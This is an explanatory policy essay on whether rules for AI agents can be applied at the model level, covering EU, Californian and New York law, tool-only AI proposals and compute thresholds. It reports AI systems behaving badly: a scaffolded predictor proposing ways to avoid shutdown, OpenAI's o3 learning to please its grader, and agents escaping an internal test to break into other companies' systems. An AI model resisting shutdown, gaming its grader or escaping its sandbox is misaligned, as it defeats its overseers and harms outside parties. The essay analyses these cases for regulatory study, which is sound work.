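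In the Code, "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, which can include versions with different tools. Tests must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by adapting the scaffold, tools and computing budget or by fine-tuning. The developer must at least match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model in the scenarios under study. It must also match the conditions of expected use, for example by testing with an equivalent scaffold. If it knows how other companies use similar models and cannot rule out similar use of its own model, it must also account for that use.

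The Code also requires a safety margin. The developer chooses its size but must allow for capability improvements after the test and for the possibility that the test understated what the model can do. The developer then has to justify the margin in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

A new scaffold can require the model's developer to revise that report, even if another company built the scaffold. The developer must do so if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples include access to additional tools, a large increase in computing power at the time of use, and a material change in how AI systems use the model. Developers must in any case update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

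Before the Commission could impose fines, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' published tests with these requirements. The reported methods included flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests. Some of the reported tests on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers counted a success if any of five attempts worked.

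### When a company that builds on a model becomes its provider

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that took more than a third as much compute as training the original model as an indication of this. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission uses a third of the relevant compute threshold instead.

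A scaffold alone uses no training compute, so it falls below this limit however much it improves the agent. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the limit. In one situation, however, a company that adds only a scaffold becomes the provider of the model. The table applies the guidelines to a company that starts with another developer's model.

| What the company does | Does it take on duties for the model? |
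|---|---|
| Adds a scaffold and sells the agent in the EU | No, but it may have duties as the provider of an AI system |
| Does the same with a model whose developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU | Yes, in addition to any duties for the system |
| Fine-tunes the model with no more than a third of the original compute | Normally no |
| Fine-tunes the model with more than a third of the original compute | Normally yes |

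If the original model posed systemic risk, a company that crosses the one-third limit must also test its modified model and reduce the risks. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, which covers developments up to July 2026, lists no newer version of the guidelines.

The duties for a system depend mainly on its use. An agent that screens job applicants may count as high-risk, while one that repairs code for a programmer usually will not. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many of the high-risk duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A company that builds a hiring agent around someone else's model therefore has more than a year before those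 duties apply.

The amendment also changed who supervises agents. If the same company or group develops both the model and the system built on it, the AI Office is now the system's only supervisor, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force, strengthening AI* (2026) explains. OpenAI's Codex would be an example. The new rule does not cover an agent that an unrelated company builds on the same models.

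### California, New York and the federal order

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines an AI model as a machine-based system that infers how to produce outputs, which is close to the EU's wording for an AI system. But the law's duties apply only to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes fine-tuning but not running a finished model.

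Frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A company that only adds a scaffold to someone else's model has none of these duties, regardless of its revenue or what the agent can do.

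Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended act closely follows California's approach and places duties on developers that train frontier models, but it shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Adding a scaffold does not make a company a developer under this law either.

The US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, and it places no duty on anyone who builds a scaffold around a model already on the market. An October analysis in Lawfare argued that the government's use of export controls had nonetheless produced a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release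 information about the framework, so outsiders could not tell which scaffolds or computing budgets government testers would use.

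## Whether tool-only rules can be kept at the model level

The laws in California, New York and the European Union put duties on companies that train large models, but none forbids turning a model into an agent. Some researchers want a tool-only rule, which would permit AI that answers requests but forbid AI that pursues goals over many steps on its own. The simplest way to enforce such a rule would be at the model level. A regulator would test each trained model once, before release, and the result would hold regardless of the software people later built around it. This would work only if the test could show whether the model will remain a tool.

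### Proposals for AI without agency

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. They divide agency into three parts: intelligence, the range of actions open to a system, and goal-directedness, which means preferring one outcome to another. In their view, an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger. A Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to state a probability. One part would generate theories that could explain the evidence, and another would average over those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true.

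Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, uses "tool AI" more loosely. In *The Hopium Wars*, he defines it as controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. His definition includes self-driving cars, which act without waiting for instructions, so his rule would permit some agents. He wants governments to approve AI as they approve drugs and jet engines, with numerical limits on how often it may fail. AI that matches people at essentially all mental work would stay off the market until someone showed how to control it. Tegmark expects the first such AI to combine language models with memory, databases and other tools, so a regulator would have to approve the scaffold along with the weights.

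In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark goes further and suggests not deploying the most powerful networks. Developers would instead use them to write ordinary programs, each with a proof that it meets a formal specification, and a short program would check the proof. In his group's tests, AI wrote such programs for 82 per cent of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. Only the developer would have the network, so nobody else could put a scaffold around it. But the developer still could, and the method needs a formal specification, which most office work lacks.

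Another physicist, Anthony Aguirre, wants the strictest rules for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He counts a system as highly autonomous if it can do long tasks with little supervision or if somebody could easily make it do so. A model therefore doesn't count as a tool just because nobody has written a scaffold for it yet. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous.

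Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in September Senator Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and renewed his call for a pause in advanced AI development. The proposed ban concerns how capable an AI is more than whether it can act on its own, so by itself it would leave weaker agents legal.

### Putting a predictor in a loop

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn even a Scientist AI into an agent by writing a scaffold that repeatedly queries it for the next step an agent would take toward some goal, carries out the answer and adds the result to the next query. They point out that people can use an ordinary language model the same way even if its developer trained it only to predict text.

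A system built from a predictor and a scaffold can resist being shut down even if the predictor has no preference either way. Suppose the scaffold prompts the predictor for what a capable agent would do after its operators had tried to shut it down. An honest predictor may describe a way to avoid the shutdown, and the scaffold will then carry it out. So the system isn't necessarily less dangerous than a real agent, even though the predictor's answers depend on what is probably true and don't change to get around people who try to stop it.

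In the later design, systems that need agency get it from the scaffold, where people can inspect it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that compares the chance of harm if the system gives an answer with the chance if it withholds the answer. The comparison uses log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of harm. If *p* is 1 per cent when the answer is withheld and 2 per cent when it is given, giving the answer raises the log-odds by about 0.70. If the limit on that rise were 0.5, the system would withhold the answer.

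They also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

*P*(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

Suppose all possible predictors are sorted into bands by how well they meet the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that *C* is small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. These arguments are about a design and have not yet been tested in experiments.

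The bound covers only goals that arise inside the predictor. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio helps lead, excludes deliberate misuse and agents built on top of the predictor. It adds that LawZero is now working on such agents, an aim Bengio had already named in *Introducing LawZero*. He also told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons".

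A model-level rule could therefore require a predictor without goals of its own. This would remove one source of danger but would not guarantee that the predictor stays a tool. The guardrail is also part of the scaffold, so anyone with a copy of the weights could run the predictor without it.

### What a test of the model could establish

Suppose a regulator licenses models as tools after testing them without a scaffold. If scaffolds add capability, a model could pass the test and still become a capable agent once someone gives it a scaffold. Testing with today's best scaffold would help but would not cover scaffolds written later, so the regulator would have to check each new combination of model and scaffold.

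If scaffolds only expose what training put into the weights, one test before release could be enough, provided the testers get the model to perform close to its limit. That is hard to do, as GPT-3.5's scores on the Game of 24 showed.

Even perfect elicitation would leave a problem for a tool-only rule, because elicitation measures what a model can do, while the rule concerns how people use it. Almost any model that can read an error message and choose a sensible next command can work as an agent in a 60-line loop. A rule against models that could become agents would therefore ban nearly every capable general model, while one based only on how a model behaves without a loop would permit nearly all of them. A regulator could set an intermediate limit, such as a maximum time horizon in a good scaffold, but that would restrict how capable agents can be without keeping AI a tool.

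If training teaches models to do what scaffolds now do, it becomes right to test the weights again. Behaviors such as planning, checking results and continuing after a failure would show up in a minimal scaffold, and the results with plain coding sessions suggest that leading models already have many of them. But such a model is already more than a tool when the developer releases it, so a rule that applies only when someone builds a product would come too late.

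The problem can arise as early as internal testing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test inside the company and broke into the systems of several other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, Tegmark called passive chatbots "so yesterday". The escaped agents were not a customer's product, so a rule for companies that build products on other people's models would not have applied. To prevent a case like this, a tool-only rule would have to cover training and internal tests.

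### Lowering a compute threshold

A threshold based on training compute also doesn't account for enhancements people add after training. Suppose a legislature sets the limit at 10²⁶ operations, the figure in California's law, because it believes models trained with less are safe without enhancements. If later techniques have a compute-equivalent gain of *g*, a model trained with 10²⁶/*g* operations could perform as well as an unenhanced model at the limit. With the gains of 5 to 20 that Davidson and colleagues often found, the threshold would have to fall to between 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁴. A gain of 10 would put it at 10²⁵, which is also the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

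No legislature should adopt these numbers as they stand, because the gains vary widely between tests. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training on carefully cleaned scientific text, combined with majority voting, produced a gain above 2,000 on two mathematics tests. Dividing the same limit by 2,000 would give 5 × 10²², which is below the level at which the EU normally counts a model as general-purpose. Other techniques produced no gain on some tests. Most of the figures also come from old models and from techniques other than scaffolds.

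Nobody knows how the gains combine, either. If gains of 5 and 20 multiply, the total is 100 and the threshold falls to 10²⁴ operations. If both techniques fix the same mistakes, the total may be little more than 20. Many techniques also work only once a model is large enough, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations might gain much less than twentyfold. Even a well-chosen threshold would not separate tools from agents, because a developer could use the same amount of computation for either.

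### Other places to attach a rule

A government could instead regulate how developers train and test models, who may use them and what people build with them. The table compares five options.

| Rule | Who must comply | An easy way round it | If anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on agentic training | Developers | Train on records of another agent's work | Outsiders can do the forbidden training |
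| Margins on model tests | Developers and testers | Test with a poor scaffold or a small budget | The margin must cover all later improvements |
| Conditions on hosted access | Companies that run models for customers | Disguise a long job as separate questions | Users can avoid the host entirely |
| Duties on builders and deployers | Anyone who builds or runs an agent | Work anonymously or from abroad | The duties still apply, but only to people the authorities can find |
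| Limits on measured agency | Whoever controls the model's internal workings | Make the scaffold supply the persistence | Users can remove the controls |

Bengio and colleagues describe a predictor that would be trained under a very strict limit. Its developer could not reward it for the effects of its answers, or even choose between saved versions by how well their predictions turned out after release. A law imposing this limit would probably forbid most agentic post-training. Some evidence supports such a limit, since OpenAI's o3 became more inclined to please its grader during reinforcement learning. But a model can also learn an agent's habits without rewards. Yang, Chai and Wen trained a small model on rewritten records of GPT-5.5's runs, and it learned such habits. A law would have to cover training on these records too, and inspectors would need access to training data and logs.

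Limits on training are especially weak once weights are public. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. For a model of that size, the further training they studied would typically cost under $500,000, and sometimes less than $5,000. Many companies and some individuals could afford that.

A safety margin depends on honest and skilful testing, and on whether the developer can correct a mistake. If a better scaffold appears, a company that hosts its own model can add protections or withdraw the model. A company can't recall weights it has published, so the margin has to cover every improvement in scaffolds for as long as people find the model useful. If scaffolds can add capability without limit, no margin is certain to be large enough.

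Hosted access gives the developer more control, because customers send requests to its computers and never receive the weights. A minimal scaffold resends its whole record with every call, which makes an agent fairly easy to recognise. The developer could limit the number of steps, require approval for certain tools or close an account. Other scaffolds would be harder to spot, such as the system that solved the Towers of Hanoi, where each call looked like a small, separate puzzle. Conditions on customers also don't cover agents that the developer runs itself.

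Aguirre would add controls to the chips so that they stop working unless an authority regularly renews their permission. In principle, these controls could apply even to people who run downloaded weights. He also proposes capping any one AI system at 10²⁰ operations per second, which he roughly equates to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A single agent needs only a tiny fraction of that, so the cap might limit a very large system but would not stop ordinary agents.

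Duties on builders and deployers apply where people decide what an agent may do. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises current law for regulating technical components more than how agents operate. New risks often appear when somebody gives an agent another tool, and these risks may have little to do with the purpose its provider declared. Rules for large developers can also miss a capable agent from a small company. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly finds that laws govern an agent's actions only through deployers' general duties and a requirement for a stop button. Its example is a medical system in an Indian clinic that can order a confirmatory test without asking a person. The system complies with the Indian rules the study considers, and would comply with European rules if its maker sold it in Europe.

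When an agent causes harm, the model's developer, the scaffold's author and the company using the agent may each blame the others. Aguirre proposes strict, joint and several liability for the most dangerous systems. A victim would not have to prove negligence and could claim full damages from any of the responsible companies. This would give developers a reason to care what customers build, but it would do little about an anonymous user who has downloaded the weights and can't pay damages.

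### Measuring agency directly

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose limiting agency itself. They would measure how rigidly a system keeps its preferences, how much it does without asking people, and how persistently it pursues a goal after setbacks. A regulator could require tests of all three, set different limits for different industries, and ban systems above a ceiling. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher scores.

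The measurements would come from inside the model. As a language model processes text, it passes a long list of numbers, *h*, from layer to layer. Researchers would train a simple program, called a probe, to recognise the pattern in *h* that goes with, for example, persistence. They could then change the model's behaviour while it runs by replacing *h* with

*h* + *αv*,

where *v* is the direction associated with persistence and *α* sets the strength and sign of the change. A controller would adjust *α* until a second probe gave the desired score between −1 and 1. Boddy and Joseph call these controls "agency sliders". An agent that helps run a power station might get low settings for rigidity and independence but a high one for persistence.

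A model can't hide its agency from this method just by choosing its words carefully. But Boddy and Joseph present no experiment, and the work they build on used such probes to detect a model's beliefs about its user's age, gender, education and social class. A disposition to keep pursuing a goal may be harder to detect. The probe could also give a positive result when a model is only reading about persistence and is not itself persistent.

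Boddy and Joseph define agency as a property of the whole system, but they probe only the model. A few lines of scaffold code can make the system persistent even if the model's own score is low, so regulators would also have to test the behaviour of the complete agent.

### The defence of model-level rules

Despite these problems, there is a good practical case for regulating models. Training a leading model takes so much money and specialised hardware that only a few companies can do it. A government can identify these companies, inspect their work and stop a release. But almost anyone can write a scaffold, and a ban on 60-line programs would be nearly impossible to enforce.

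Most of the growth in agents' time horizons seems to have come from better models, which strengthens this case. Limiting models' abilities would therefore limit most agents that people could build from them, including agents whose builders the authorities never find.

This argument supports a limit on capability much more than a tool-only rule. A government that licensed a very capable model as a tool would have approved most of what a very capable agent needs, and the user could add the rest in an afternoon. To prevent dangerous agents by controlling models, the government has to judge each model by the agent that users could build with it.

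That judgement matters most before a developer publishes the weights. After publication, limits on training and conditions on access no longer constrain users, and regulators can enforce duties only on the deployers they can find. This is already a concern, because openly available models can do demanding software work. A regulator would have good reason to require more elicitation before publication than before hosted release, including fine-tuning and tests with several scaffolds, and to set a larger safety margin.
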